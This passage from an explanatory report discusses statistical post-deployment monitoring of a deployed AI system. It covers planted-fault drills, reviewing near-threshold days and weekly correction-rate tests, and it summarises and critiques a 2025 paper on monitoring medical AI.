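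A few times a year, the manager could also add a realistic fault to a copy of the day's records and let the reviewer handle the notice as usual. Unlike a replay, this measures how long a review takes and whether the reviewer finds the fault. The manager has to reveal the test before the reviewer withdraws a model version or writes to customers.

Some unflagged days need review too, but choosing them at random finds few problems. If the monitor misses one problem a year, reviewing 12 random unflagged days a year would find a missed problem about once in 29 years. Reviewing days that scored just under the threshold is a better use of the time. With a 28-day window, scores between 2.28 and 2.82 in either direction occur on about 2.3 per cent of ordinary days, or eight days a year in one series. A fault of three standard deviations produces a score in that range about 18 per cent of the time,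 so eight extra reviews a year would catch around two fifths of the faults of that size that the threshold misses. The daily sample of 40 replies is still needed to catch faults that leave every score near zero.

The company should also record which flags led somebody to change something, and which problems were found another way. The second list matters more because it shows what the monitor missed. The company should not draw quick conclusions from either list. If seven flags from one series have all been false, the true share of useful flags could still be as high as a third. Before dropping that series, the company should check whether it detects any artificial problem that the others miss.

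### The case for formal tests in medicine

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for much stricter checks on medical AI in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. They cite a review in which only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. Hospitals often rely on occasional manual checks of average performance, which can come too late and can hide harm to particular groups of patients.

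They propose treating monitoring as a series of statistical tests with stated error rates. One test checks whether the incoming data have changed. Another checks whether performance has fallen below a required level, or by more than a tolerated amount since release. This second test differs from a trailing-window monitor because a system can be unusual and still good enough, or steadily bad without being unusual.

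The mail-order company could use such a test on its weekly sample of 280 replies. Suppose it decides that staff should need to correct no more than 8 per cent. If the true share is exactly 8 per cent, the sample contains 22.4 corrections on average, with a standard deviation of √(280 × 0.08 × 0.92) = 4.5. Chance alone produces 31 or more in only about 4 per cent of weeks, so at that point the company can conclude that the replies are below standard. The limit doesn't depend on recent weeks, so a slow decline can't raise it. However, the test is slow, because a single week's sample would miss a rise to 11 per cent nearly half the time.

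The argument for stating error rates in advance is sound, and a hospital has more reason than a shop to insist on it. But Dolin and colleagues offer a position and a framework, with no trial showing that patients do better. Their tests assume that cases within each period are independent, and the stated error rates may be wrong if they are not. The tests of performance also need correct answers for comparison, which in medicine may be expensive, late or unavailable. The paper leaves gradual decline as an open problem and excludes generative systems such as language models. The company's system is generative, but the calculation is the same once a person has marked each sampled reply as right or wrong.
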